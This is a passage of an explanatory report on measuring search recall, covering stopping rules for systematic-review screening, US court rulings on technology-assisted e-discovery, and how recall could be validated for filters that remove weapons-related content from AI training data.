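They also tried a shortcut that needs no random draws and instead treats the records most recently read in ranked order as if they were a random sample of what was left. This saved slightly more reading, 17%, and fell short in only 1% of runs. The shortcut is safe if highly ranked records are at least as likely to be relevant as unread ones. A bad classifier makes the team read more when the sample is drawn at random, but it does not weaken the guarantee. Under the shortcut, a classifier that puts an unfamiliar kind of relevant study at the bottom of the list could end the review too soon.

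### Estimating the total from two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Reviewers can do the same with two searches, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose one search finds 80 relevant studies and another finds 60, with 48 in common. The first search found 48 of the second search's 60, or 80%. If the second search's studies are a fair sample of all the relevant ones, the first search found 80% of those too, so the total is

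80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the searches found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different studies, and about eight are missing. Chapman's version of the formula adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end, which gives 81 × 61 / 49 − 1, or 99.8 studies in total. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses this version to count unreported infections.

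The method requires independent searches. Suppose there are 150 relevant studies, and 50 of them use terms that neither search includes. The searches can still find 80 and 60 of the other 100, with 48 in common. The estimated total is again 100 and apparent recall is 92%, but true recall is 92 / 150, or 61%. Reviewers could not detect this error from the calculation. The estimate is also too low if both searches tend to find the same easy studies, because that increases the overlap. It is too high if the searches tend to find different studies. With an overlap of 30 instead of 48, the estimate would be 160.

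Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, replace the two searches with five classifiers that take turns choosing records for one human reviewer. They count the relevant records that exactly one classifier has proposed, f1, and those that exactly two have proposed, f2. Chao's estimator, a formula from ecology, then gives the number that none has proposed:

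missed = f1² / (2 × f2)

The formula follows from a model in which each relevant record is proposed λ times on average and the number of proposals follows a Poisson distribution. The probabilities of zero, one and two proposals are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ) / 2. The square of the second divided by twice the third equals the probability of zero proposals, which is the chance that a record is missed. If some records are harder to find than others, λ varies, and the formula gives a lower bound on the number missed.

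In their example, a review has 2,481 records, 120 of them relevant. After 500 decisions, the reviewer had found 92 relevant records, of which 40 were proposed by exactly one classifier and 33 by exactly two. The estimated number missed is 40² / (2 × 33), or about 24, which gives a total of 116 relevant records with a 95% interval of 103 to 145. Estimated recall is therefore 79%, close to the true 77%. A cautious version of the stopping rule uses the upper end of the interval, which would put recall at 63%, so the review would continue.

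Bron and colleagues report good results on several datasets. They argue that the estimator's assumptions hold because the classifiers search independently, so one classifier finding a record doesn't change the others' chances of finding it. But all five classifiers depend on the same reviewer's labels, so they could all miss the same group of relevant records. Those records would add nothing to f1 or f2.

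### Extending the curve of finds

Counting-process rules use the rate at which relevant documents appear as people read down the ranking. The software fits a curve to that rate and extends it over the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones remain. The review stops if the number already found is a large enough share of the estimated total. Otherwise, people read another batch and the software fits the curve again.

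Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, noticed that the curve depended only on documents people had read. They trained a classifier on the existing labels, applied it to the unread documents and fitted the curve to both, which takes no extra human reading. They tested the change on three sets of medical reviews and three other collections. These are the averages for a 90% recall target:

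| Collection | Share read, curve alone | Share read, with classifier | Recall, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 medical reviews (2017) | 28.1% | 15.3% | 98.9% |
| 30 medical reviews (2018) | 29.3% | 13.7% | 98.3% |
| 31 medical reviews (2019) | 28.3% | 22.1% | 99.6% |
| Enron emails | 42.5% | 8.8% | 97.2% |
| Jeb Bush's emails as governor of Florida | 5.9% | 2.8% | 99.9% |
| News articles | 19.3% | 3.8% | 97.2% |

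The rule with the classifier reached 90% recall on every topic except two of the 45 news categories. On the Bush emails, a method that samples from the whole ranking required people to read 77% of the collection and still fell short on about 6% of topics.

The averages are far above the target, and lowering the target hardly changes them. On the Enron emails, the rule had people read 8.8% of the collection whether the target was 70%, 80% or 90%. A team therefore can't use the rule to trade recall for less reading. The rule's reliability also depends on how the classifier is trained. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson adjusted the training to compensate for the rarity of relevant documents. Without that adjustment, recall on the Enron emails fell to 79% and the rule missed the 90% target on every topic. The random-draw test doesn't depend on the adjustment, but it usually requires much more reading.

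### Does a missed study change the answer?

Researchers usually do a systematic review to answer a question, so they can remove some of the studies, repeat the analysis and see whether the answer changes.

Norman and colleagues did this with 48 reviews of medical tests from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health research. They re-ran 400 meta-analyses, the calculations that combine several studies into one estimate, as if the reviewers had screened ranked records and stopped early. With a combination of stopping rules, recall averaged 70% across the reviews' main meta-analyses, yet the estimates of the tests' accuracy were off by only 1.3 percentage points on average. When people recalculate published estimates from the complete data, their results typically differ by about 2 points.

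At 95% recall, the average error was about 0.1 points. Norman and colleagues conclude that 95% recall is sufficient for the main result but not necessary, since estimates stayed within about 2 points on average at recall as low as 30%. But individual estimates could be off by as much as 8 points, even under a conservative rule.

The number of studies found mattered more than the fraction of relevant studies found. Adding the last study moved the estimate by up to 16 points in meta-analyses of at least five studies, up to 2 points in those with at least 20, and up to 1 point in those with at least 50. Many of the smaller analyses were unstable even with every available study included, so high recall could not have made them reliable.

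Norman and colleagues summarise other researchers' tests of what happens when reviewers search only PubMed, a free medical database. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues found that conclusions changed in 36% of randomly chosen reviews, but in only 11% of those with at least ten studies. The most common change was lower confidence in the result. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, Marshall and colleagues (2019) found that estimates moved by 5% or more in 19% of meta-analyses, equally often for and against the treatment. Halladay and colleagues found a significant difference between studies inside and outside PubMed in one meta-analysis in 50.

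The results are less reassuring when a search loses most of the evidence on one outcome. *Search methods for prognostic factor systematic reviews* took a review with four main meta-analyses and removed the studies that a narrow database search had missed. Two of the meta-analyses changed, and one of those shrank from ten studies to three. The other two couldn't change, because the missing studies had no data on their outcomes. For single screening, *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites one analysis in which conclusions changed substantially in three of six screenings and another in which none changed.

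Missing studies matter little to a meta-analysis if they resemble the ones found, but studies that a search systematically misses may be different. Norman and colleagues cite a finding that trials listed in EMBASE but not in PubMed report consistently smaller effects, although such trials are usually too few to change the combined result much. For a forget set, the corresponding test would be to train a model on the documents that the search missed and measure what it can do.

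### Official guidance on automated screening

In 2024, Callaghan and colleagues reported that the Cochrane Handbook mentioned ranked screening but did not recommend stopping before the end of the list or help reviewers tell sound stopping rules from poor ones. They propose that a sound rule should let the team set a recall target, come with a stated confidence level, and not require any setting that the team could choose well only if it already knew the results. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row meets none of these conditions.

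Many reviewers stop early anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 reviews in which software had excluded records that no person read. The reviewers did not state their stopping rule in 57 of these reviews, and they discussed the possible biases in only seven.

In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations issued a joint statement, written by Flemyng and colleagues, that allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. Reviewers must also keep human oversight and report any use that involves judgement. The detailed RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) guidelines sort uses of AI into categories. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, place all AI screening in the category that requires validation within the review. Cochrane explains that this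 means reviewers must test the tool on their own review and judge its performance adequate, for example by comparing it with human performance. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what performance is good enough.

Cochrane is running its own trial of two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, on 10 to 15 review updates, and expected results in late 2026. Under the screening limits in Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the trial drops a tool if its estimated recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. Both recall thresholds come from a survey of users, in which about three quarters expected more than 80% and about three quarters expected less than 95%.

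The second limit is easier to meet than it sounds. A tool that found 17 of 20 relevant studies would have an estimated recall of 85% and an interval from 62% to 97%, so it would stay in the trial. A certification rule would instead require the lower end of the interval to reach the target. Gartlehner discloses that his institution owns a stake in Nested Knowledge.

### Recent tests of language models

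Besides its test on four medical reviews, *Every Record or Rank and Stop* describes a run over 38 topics in which a language model found 191 of 202 relevant records, or 94.6%. The 95% interval is roughly 90% to 97%, so we can't tell from this result whether the model meets the customary target. The abstracts of the 11 missed records lacked the deciding term, and a person reading only the abstracts might well have missed them too.

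Results also vary by subject. *Accuracy of Cloud-Based Large Language Models to Screen Abstracts* tested gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on five reviews. The model scored each abstract five times from 1 (definitely exclude) to 5 (definitely include), and the researchers kept every abstract that averaged above 1. Even with this lenient cutoff, recall ranged from 90% for a review of rare infections to 98% for one of cancer treatments. A team that relied on the cancer result would have overestimated recall for the infections review, which is one reason RAISE requires teams to validate the tool in each review.

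*Audited large language model triage for systematic review screening* describes a much larger test by Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare. The board compared ten models on 419 Cochrane reviews and tested the chosen combination on another 133. The 419 reviews had 26,892 records, an average of 64 each, whereas a full database search often returns thousands. Published reviews also list the studies they included, so a model may have seen some of the answers during training. Cochrane's trial reduces that risk by using updates that are still in progress. The trial will also record which of the tools' errors change a meta-analysis or the reviewers' certainty in its result.

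## What recall have courts accepted, and what does acceptance mean?

US courts ask whether a party made a reasonable search, given what the case is about and what further searching would cost. They don't start from a recall target, whereas systematic reviewers usually choose one, such as 95%, and try to reach it.

In federal civil lawsuits, Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure entitles each side to documents that are relevant, not privileged and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges weigh six factors to decide what is proportional: the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the documents would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Rule 26(g)(1) requires a lawyer to sign every response to a document request. By signing, the lawyer certifies that,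 to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable.

Neither rule mentions recall. Ahmadia and colleagues complain that federal courts have rarely explained, in general terms, what counts as a successful search, so litigants have no standard for judging their own. Judges have been clearer that the rules don't demand perfection. In a 2014 ruling that Ahmadia and colleagues quote, the judge wrote that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process" and that the parties owed each other a diligent, good-faith effort.

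### The first approvals

Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, was the first US judge to approve TAR, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012). Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, for gender discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides had agreed to use TAR but disagreed about how.

MSL wanted to rank the emails and then review and hand over only the top 40,000, which it expected to cost $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew what the other emails contained. If stopping at 40,000 left out many important documents, the low cost would not justify it.

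The protocol that Peck approved had three main steps. MSL's lawyers coded a random sample of 2,399 emails as a baseline. They then trained the software in up to seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents in each. Finally, they were to read a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software had rejected. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document it read in these steps, including the irrelevant ones, unless it was privileged.

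The plaintiffs objected that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant emails the final sample could contain. Peck replied that it was too early to decide and that the answer would depend on the cost, how large the case became and what the missed emails said. One "hot" document might mean retraining the software or trying another method, while several that added nothing might not matter.

Suppose 24 of the 2,399 rejected emails (1%) had been relevant. MSL would have missed about 30,000 relevant emails among its three million. Recall would be 57% if the search had found 40,000 relevant emails, and 77% if it had found 100,000. Under Peck's approach, either figure might be acceptable if the 24 emails were repetitive, but might not be if one of them was a memo about paying women less.

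The plaintiffs also argued that Rule 26(g) obliged MSL's lawyers to certify that the production was complete. Peck answered that the rule doesn't require this, and that no lawyer could honestly certify it for more than three million emails, whatever the search method. The rule's words "complete and correct" apply only to initial disclosures, in which a party lists the evidence it may use to support its case. The district judge, Andrew Carter, later upheld Peck's decision and said that no review tool guarantees perfection, according to a client alert from the law firm Reed Smith (2012).

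Three years later, in a lawsuit between two mining companies, Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*, approved another TAR protocol. Peck wrote that it was now "black letter law" (settled law) that courts will let a party use TAR if it wants to. That rule permits TAR but sets no level of recall. The two companies had written the protocol themselves, and Peck told their lawyers that it was somewhat vague and declined to endorse it for other cases. K&L Gates' *Magistrate Judge Peck Addresses TAR, Provides Insight on Important Issues* notes that the opinion also left open how much a party must reveal about its training documents, because these parties had agreed to share theirs. In July 2015, Peck appointed Maura Grossman as special master for the TAR disputes. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the court adopted a protocol that September for checking whether each side's production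 was adequate.

### Where the 75% target comes from

Lawyers often treat recall of about 75% to 80% as good enough. In the decisions discussed here, the 75% figure comes from the parties, not the judges.

*Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* (2012) concerned three aircraft hangars near Washington that collapsed in a snowstorm. The defendants had an estimated two million documents and wanted to use TAR, but the other parties objected. Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order*, filed in April 2012, proposed to stop once sampling showed that the software had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. To defend that figure, Landow's lawyers cited average recall of 59.3% when people read every document, which they expected to take 20,000 hours and cost $2 million, and the STAIRS study's figure of 20% for keyword search. They also said that no party had ever been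 required to sample the documents its human reviewers had rejected.

The same research put average recall for TAR at 76.7%, so Landow was promising roughly what it expected the software to deliver. The target also covered only the software's selection, not the lawyers' review that would follow.

Judge James Chamblin allowed the plan over the objections. K&L Gates' *Virginia State Court Judge Allows Defendants to Use Predictive Coding* reproduces his order, which is one paragraph long and contains no recall figure. Chamblin left the other parties free to challenge the production's completeness after receiving it. He therefore approved the use of TAR in a case where one side had proposed 75% recall, but did not rule that 75% was enough.

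eDiscovery Daily's *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?* gives the results. The software selected about 173,000 of 1.3 million documents. Lawyers checked about 400 of those and found that 80% were relevant. They also sampled the rejected documents, and about 2.9% were possibly relevant. Recall can be worked out from these figures:

1. The software found about 0.80 × 173,000 = 138,400 relevant documents.
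2. It missed about 0.029 × 1,127,000 = 32,700.
3. Recall was about 138,400 / (138,400 + 32,700), or 81%.

The estimate is above the target, but it may not be precise enough to show that true recall was above it too. If the lawyers also read roughly 400 of the rejected documents, uncertainty in elusion alone would put recall anywhere from about 70% to 89%. Landow had promised only that the estimate would reach 75%.

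The 75% figure appears again in a lawsuit by air passengers who accused several airlines of fixing prices. United Airlines and the passengers agreed that United would aim for estimated recall of at least 75%, and higher if possible with reasonable effort and "a reasonable level of precision". They set no minimum for precision. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018) describes the consequences.

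One business day before its deadline, United reported results from its control set, along with counts from a separate validation sample. The passengers' lawyers calculated recall and precision from those counts and got very different figures:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by United from the control set | 85% | 58% |
| Calculated from the validation sample | 97.4% | 16.7% |

After almost three months of correspondence, United admitted that it had misreported the control-set figures and that the correct figures matched the validation sample. It had handed over more than 3.5 million documents, of which only about 600,000 were responsive. At 58% precision, about two million would have been responsive. The passengers had 70 lawyers reading documents, and most of United's were irrelevant.

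The passengers asked for six more months. United replied that the passengers had always pressed for high recall and "got what they bargained for". Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly pointed to the agreement's words about precision and granted the extension, but said there would be no further extensions.

Kollar-Kotelly applied the ordinary good-cause test for changing a court schedule. She did not impose a sanction, and she saw no need to decide whether United had "dumped" documents on its opponents. Her opinion also doesn't decide whether the search was reasonable. She called United's defence of its precision irrelevant to the question of more time.

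A developer filtering training data could reach 97.4% recall in the same way, but at 16.7% precision it would discard five harmless documents for every hazardous one.

### Orders about how to measure recall

In more recent disputes, judges have specified how a party must measure recall, but not how high it must be. In 2024, a federal court in California considered this in a group of lawsuits by passengers who said Uber drivers had sexually assaulted them. Uber had agreed to disclose its recall and prevalence, but not the counts behind them. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the court required Uber to disclose both figures and declined to set a percentage for either.

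The counts matter because a recall estimate of 85% is much less certain if it comes from finding 17 of 20 relevant documents than if it comes from finding 340 of 400.

ACEDS reports that the court also refused to let Uber validate its search with an elusion sample alone. The court instead required the *Broiler Chicken* design, which samples all three groups of documents.

Magistrate Judge Singh in New Jersey reached the same result in April 2025 in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation*, where the defendant had also proposed an elusion sample. Singh was reluctant to force a method on the party doing the search, since that party normally knows its own files best. But the defendant hadn't shown that its validation was reasonable, as it was required to do. Singh was concerned about "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" and ordered the *Broiler Chicken* design. The ruling rested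 on what Singh called a limited record, so another defendant with better evidence might succeed. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS account, has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both the Uber and insulin cases.

The estimation method can matter more than the recall target. In Forrest's hypothetical example, a party that had promised 75% recall would pass with an elusion sample but fail badly with all three samples.

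Other judges have also left the method open. In lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health, a 2024 order required each party to take "reasonable steps to validate its review process" without specifying the steps.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

The most important recent decision, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, concerns a search in which a language model made the final choices. Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accuse the company of monopolising its market. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler signed the order on 30 June 2026, and the court filed it the next day. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* quotes much of the order.

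LinkedIn told the plaintiffs in May 2026 that it would first run 25 search strings over the files of 19 employees. It would then use Relativity aiR, the language-model tool from Redgrave's opioid comparison, to classify the remaining documents as responsive or not. LinkedIn used no training set, and people checked only samples of the model's classifications.

The plaintiffs asked Beeler to forbid the search strings and have the model review all 19 employees' files, arguing that the strings would remove responsive documents before the model could review them. Beeler refused, because the plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow and had not objected when LinkedIn disclosed them. She also considered the cost. Two employees alone had about 800 gigabytes of files, so all 19 would have several terabytes. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special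 Scrutiny* (2026) notes that she relied on earlier cases in which courts had let parties use search terms before conventional TAR. But she ordered the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days, and the plaintiffs could return to court if the sides could not agree on changes.

The plaintiffs also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the model's decisions. Beeler refused for two reasons. First, the parties had agreed early in the case on an order governing electronic documents, which required a party to disclose only that it would use TAR. She treated the language model as "a form of Technology Assisted Review", so LinkedIn had already done what the order required.

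Second, courts disfavour questions about how the other side searched, which lawyers call "discovery on discovery". Such questions rarely bear on the dispute itself, and they add to its cost. A party that wants answers has to point to a specific deficiency in what it received. The plaintiffs pointed only to the number of documents left after the search strings were applied, 204,444, and Beeler held that a number alone was not enough.

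Commentators disagree about how much the decision approves. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026), Peck, who has since left the bench, describes it as the first federal decision to accept a language model's final responsiveness decisions, but he also notes that the plaintiffs never challenged that use. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, observe that Beeler applied the same rules as for any other search and did not declare any approval of AI. The second reading seems closer to what happened, because Beeler received no recall figure for LinkedIn's search and made no finding about how well the model worked.

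Under this standard, the requesting party must identify a deficiency before it can see the elusion estimate, which is one of the few things that might reveal one. It can look for other evidence. In *Deal Genius v. O2Cool* (2023), according to Ahmadia and colleagues, running one more search term over the null set cast doubt on an elusion test. Forrest suggests using AI to look for gaps in the other side's production, such as emails that mention a missing attachment, periods with suspiciously few documents, or reports that appear in public filings but weren't produced. These checks are best at finding documents that leave a trace elsewhere.

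Even if the plaintiffs had won, an elusion estimate for the model would not have covered the files that the search strings had already excluded.

### What the Cerebras parties agreed to disclose

The parties to another lawsuit in the same court district, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, had settled these questions by agreement about a week earlier. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), from an e-discovery company, compares the two cases. The Cerebras parties wrote separate rules for language-model review and agreed to disclose their prompts and how they calculated their validation results. They also agreed to disclose nearly everything the LinkedIn plaintiffs later failed to get:

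| | Cerebras agreement | Schulte ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Elusion rate | Disclose | Request denied |
| Error rate | Disclose | Request denied |
| Number of human reviewers | Disclose | Request denied |
| Search terms before the model | Disclose and discuss the plan, compare results with and without the terms, and let the other side sample the excluded documents | Allowed, with an order to discuss the 25 strings |

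The most useful of these is the right to sample the excluded documents, which lets the requesting party estimate what the search terms missed.

Minerva26 concludes that lawyers who want such figures should negotiate for them at the start of a case, because a judge is unlikely to order them later. It also sees a conflict over whether language models need their own rules, since one judge in the district approved separate rules for them and, a week later, another applied the rules for TAR. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think Beeler was right and that a language model is just another engine for the same process. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because each judge applied what the parties in that case had agreed.

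### Should recall decide whether a search was adequate?

In *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review*, published in the *Federal Courts Law Review* in 2013, Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks discussed how a party could use recall and other validation statistics to meet its duty under Rule 26(g). They agreed that a search need not be perfect and that its cost must be proportionate to the case. Grossman and Cormack replied in the same journal in 2014. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, they questioned how useful recall is for judging whether discovery has succeeded.

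The best argument for measuring recall is that lawyers are bad at guessing it. The lawyers in the STAIRS study could have signed a Rule 26(g) certificate in good faith, but a sample from the null set (the documents their searches did not retrieve) would have given them reason not to sign.

One of the two main arguments against using recall as a pass mark is that the figure depends heavily on who judges relevance and which documents they sample. The same opioid review, for example, received estimates of 100% and 64%. A court that required 75% recall might reject a good search that was tested strictly and accept a worse one graded by the people who ran it.

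Recall also counts every relevant document equally. A search that finds 90% of the relevant emails but misses the one that proves the case has higher recall than a search that finds 70%, including that one. Some courts have tried to deal with this by asking for evidence of the documents' importance as well as their number. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), the validation worksheet called for an estimate of the "quantity and quality" of the documents that the review had found and missed.

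Recall is therefore more useful for detecting a bad search than for confirming a good one. If an independent test estimates recall at 20%, the search went wrong, whatever the missed documents contain, but at 80% someone still has to check how important the missed documents in the sample are. The same applies to a forget set, because one missed document with a complete recipe may matter more than a hundred that mention a pathogen in passing.

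### What a court's acceptance covers

When a court accepts a search, it resolves a dispute between two parties, and its decision depends heavily on what they did. The LinkedIn plaintiffs lost partly because their agreement required so little disclosure and partly because they had not objected to the search strings in time. The agreement also excluded text messages unless a party showed good cause, and Beeler relied on that clause to refuse a request for them. A different agreement might have required much more disclosure about the same search.

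Acceptance also depends on the value of the case. Two lawsuits could involve the same three million emails, with $50,000 at stake in one and $1 billion in the other. A search that missed 30,000 relevant emails might be reasonable in the first and inadequate in the second, even though recall would be the same.

A court also doesn't have to decide whether the statistics are sound. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* wanted Peck to test MSL's method under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, which require judges to keep unreliable expert testimony from a jury. Peck refused because those standards govern evidence at trial, not how a party searches for documents. How someone found an email doesn't determine whether a jury may see it. But Peck added that the standards would apply if MSL called an expert at trial to present the results of the search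 protocol as evidence. A developer who offers a recall figure as proof that a forget set is complete is likewise using search results as evidence, and the courts in these decisions did not test such a claim.

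## What would it take to measure recall on a training corpus?

A developer could measure a filter's recall by following the same steps as a litigant: fix the collection, define what counts as hazardous, run the search, draw a random sample from the null set, label the sample and calculate recall. Few developers have published enough detail for anyone to follow those steps. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, complains that large companies mention filtering harmful training data without explaining what they removed or how they judged the result. The researchers described their own filter for dangerous biology in detail and trained several models from scratch on the filtered data. They carried out the first three steps but did not sample the null set.

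### Fixing the collection

The main *Deep Ignorance* corpus has 409,935,485 web documents, or about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then trained the models on another 89 million documents with a larger share of scientific text, including 31 million entries from a collection of academic papers. Most of the documents the filters removed from this second set came from that collection. The two sets need separate samples because a recall estimate for web pages may not hold for journal articles.

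Filtering also shrinks the corpus, and developers usually make up the lost data. *Deep Ignorance* trained on some of the remaining documents twice, and in one version it replaced deleted scientific documents with others that its classifier had cleared. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) started from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered sets would be the same size. A recall figure has to cover the replacements too, because the model also learns from them.

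### Defining "hazardous"

*Deep Ignorance* borrowed its definition from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. WMDP's makers also supply 24,453 papers on the relevant biology and 66,360 on general biology. They used keywords to keep biosecurity topics out of the general set, so it lacks many of the borderline papers that reviewers would argue about. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that a real deployment would need a careful boundary between acceptable and unacceptable content, and that the paper does not try to draw one.

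The number of hazardous documents depends on how "hazardous" is defined. Of about 75,000 web documents that the filter's keyword list had flagged, Meta's language model Llama 3.3 classified 11.4% as on the target topics. If those documents are typical of the 34.5 million that the list flagged in the main corpus, about 3.9 million were on topic, or nearly 1% of the corpus. A narrower definition, such as documents with instructions that would help someone make a weapon, might cover only a few thousand.

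Experts also have to agree on which documents meet the definition. Suppose two experts each label 4,000 documents hazardous, with 2,667 in common. Their overlap is 50%, because both chose half of the documents that either chose. A filter that removed every document on the first expert's list and nothing else would have a recall of 67% by the second expert's list. For that filter to reach 95%, the overlap would have to be about 90%, roughly twice what Voorhees found among reviewers of ordinary search results. The developer would need to have several experts label a trial set independently, then rewrite the definition wherever they disagreed and repeat the test on new documents. This would have to be finished before the developer drew the validation sample, or the experts might adjust the definition to suit the filter.

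Some disagreements may have no good resolution. In a discussion of GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dual-use knowledge, Anthropic warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

The experts must also decide whether to count documents or shorter passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In that paper's experiments, removing individual tokens suppressed medical knowledge as well as removing whole documents did, and it damaged knowledge of biology less. A developer that filters tokens would have to calculate recall over passages or tokens, because the filter could remove only part of a document.

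### The test of the Deep Ignorance filter

The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which Llama extracted from 15,231 of the WMDP papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data. These make up 91.58% of the main corpus, or about 375 million documents. The stricter version of the filter deletes all the rest. The milder version scores the rest with a ModernBERT classifier and deletes those above a cut-off. The researchers chose a cut-off that removed about 5% of the second training set, without aiming for a particular recall.

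They tested the keyword list on documents that they had held back:

| Test documents | On-topic documents in the test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers and rewritten versions of them | 9,782 | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same, plus web documents labelled by Llama | 10,809 | 98.21% | 44.02% |

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 98% recall and 44% precision to the project's classifier, but both figures are for the keyword list. *Deep Ignorance* gives no precision or recall for ModernBERT.

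The 98% is not an estimate of recall on the main corpus. That corpus is made up entirely of web pages, and the web documents in the test came only from text that the keyword list had already flagged, so the list's recall on them had to be 100%. In the first test, the list found 9,588 of 9,782 documents, or 98.02%. Adding all 1,027 on-topic web documents to both numbers gives 10,615 of 10,809, which matches the 98.21% in the second row.

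The other test documents resemble the ones that supplied the keywords. A quarter are WMDP papers from the same collection as the 15,231. The rest are versions that a smaller Llama model rewrote as lectures, articles or exams, because the researchers worried that a filter trained on papers might fail on other kinds of writing. But the prompts for lectures and articles included an instruction to keep all the technical terms, so the rewritten versions would usually still contain the keywords. The searches in the STAIRS study missed documents that used different words for the same thing, and this test has few such documents.

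Suppose the keyword list flagged 3.9 million on-topic documents, an estimate based on Llama's labels, and one in 1,000 of the 375 million unflagged documents was also on topic. The list's recall would then be about 91%. If the rate were one in 100, recall would be about 51%. The test result would have been 98% in either case, because the test included no unflagged web pages.

Precision also changes, because it depends on how common the target is. The list's precision was 44% on the second test set, where 36% of documents were on topic, and 11% among the flagged web documents that Llama labelled.

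The researchers say they did not measure their filters' performance on the actual training data because labelling so much of it would be a significant challenge. The filtered models scored near random on some WMDP questions, and the researchers infer from this that recall was high enough. This evidence is indirect, since a model with 6.9 billion parameters may fail to learn from a few leftover documents that would be enough to teach a larger one.

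### Anthropic's filter

Chen and colleagues filtered for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their classifier scored every document, not just those with certain keywords. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some. For harmless examples, they used answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For harmful ones, they used answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without safety training.

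Their best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94. Depending on precision, an F1 of 0.94 could mean a recall anywhere from about 89% to 100%. That score was also measured on answers that a language model wrote to exam questions.

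The ranking of the classifiers did not carry over to real data. When Chen and colleagues added the top-ranked classifier as a second step, the model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions instead of worse. They suggest that real training documents may differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be hard to define in a written prompt. If the second step could only clear documents that the first had flagged, it would also have lowered recall, because overall recall is the product of the recall at each step. Anthropic reports a similar difficulty with its classifier for nuclear weapons conversations. Real conversations were often ambiguous in ways that the synthetic data had not captured well.

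Chen and colleagues also read some of the documents that the filter had flagged and found that these matched the harmful content the team wanted to remove. This is evidence of the filter's precision, but labelling only the documents that a search selects can't put a limit on how many relevant ones it missed.

### Six million documents

Assume a corpus of 400 million documents, about the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, of which 4,000 (a number invented for illustration) are hazardous. A developer wants to show with 95% confidence that its filter has a recall of at least 95%.

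1. At 95% recall, the filter may miss at most 200 of the 4,000.
2. The null set is nearly the whole corpus, so elusion may be at most 200 / 400,000,000, or 5 in 10 million.
3. By the rule of three, the developer must read 3 / 0.0000005, or 6 million, random documents from the null set and find none hazardous.

The sample would be 1.5% of the corpus. Its size depends heavily on how many hazardous documents there are:

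| Hazardous documents | Misses allowed | Random documents to read, none hazardous | Time for one person at 50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000,000 | 200,000 | 6,000 | 120 hours |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 600,000 | 6 working years |
| 4,000 | 200 | 6,000,000 | 60 working years |
| 400 | 20 | 60,000,000 | 600 working years |

The first row roughly matches the broad class that *Deep Ignorance* filtered. By this calculation, *Deep Ignorance* could have tested the keyword list's recall on the main corpus with about three weeks of one expert's reading. The same test would require an impractical amount of reading for a narrow class of truly dangerous documents, which is the class a developer would most want to certify.

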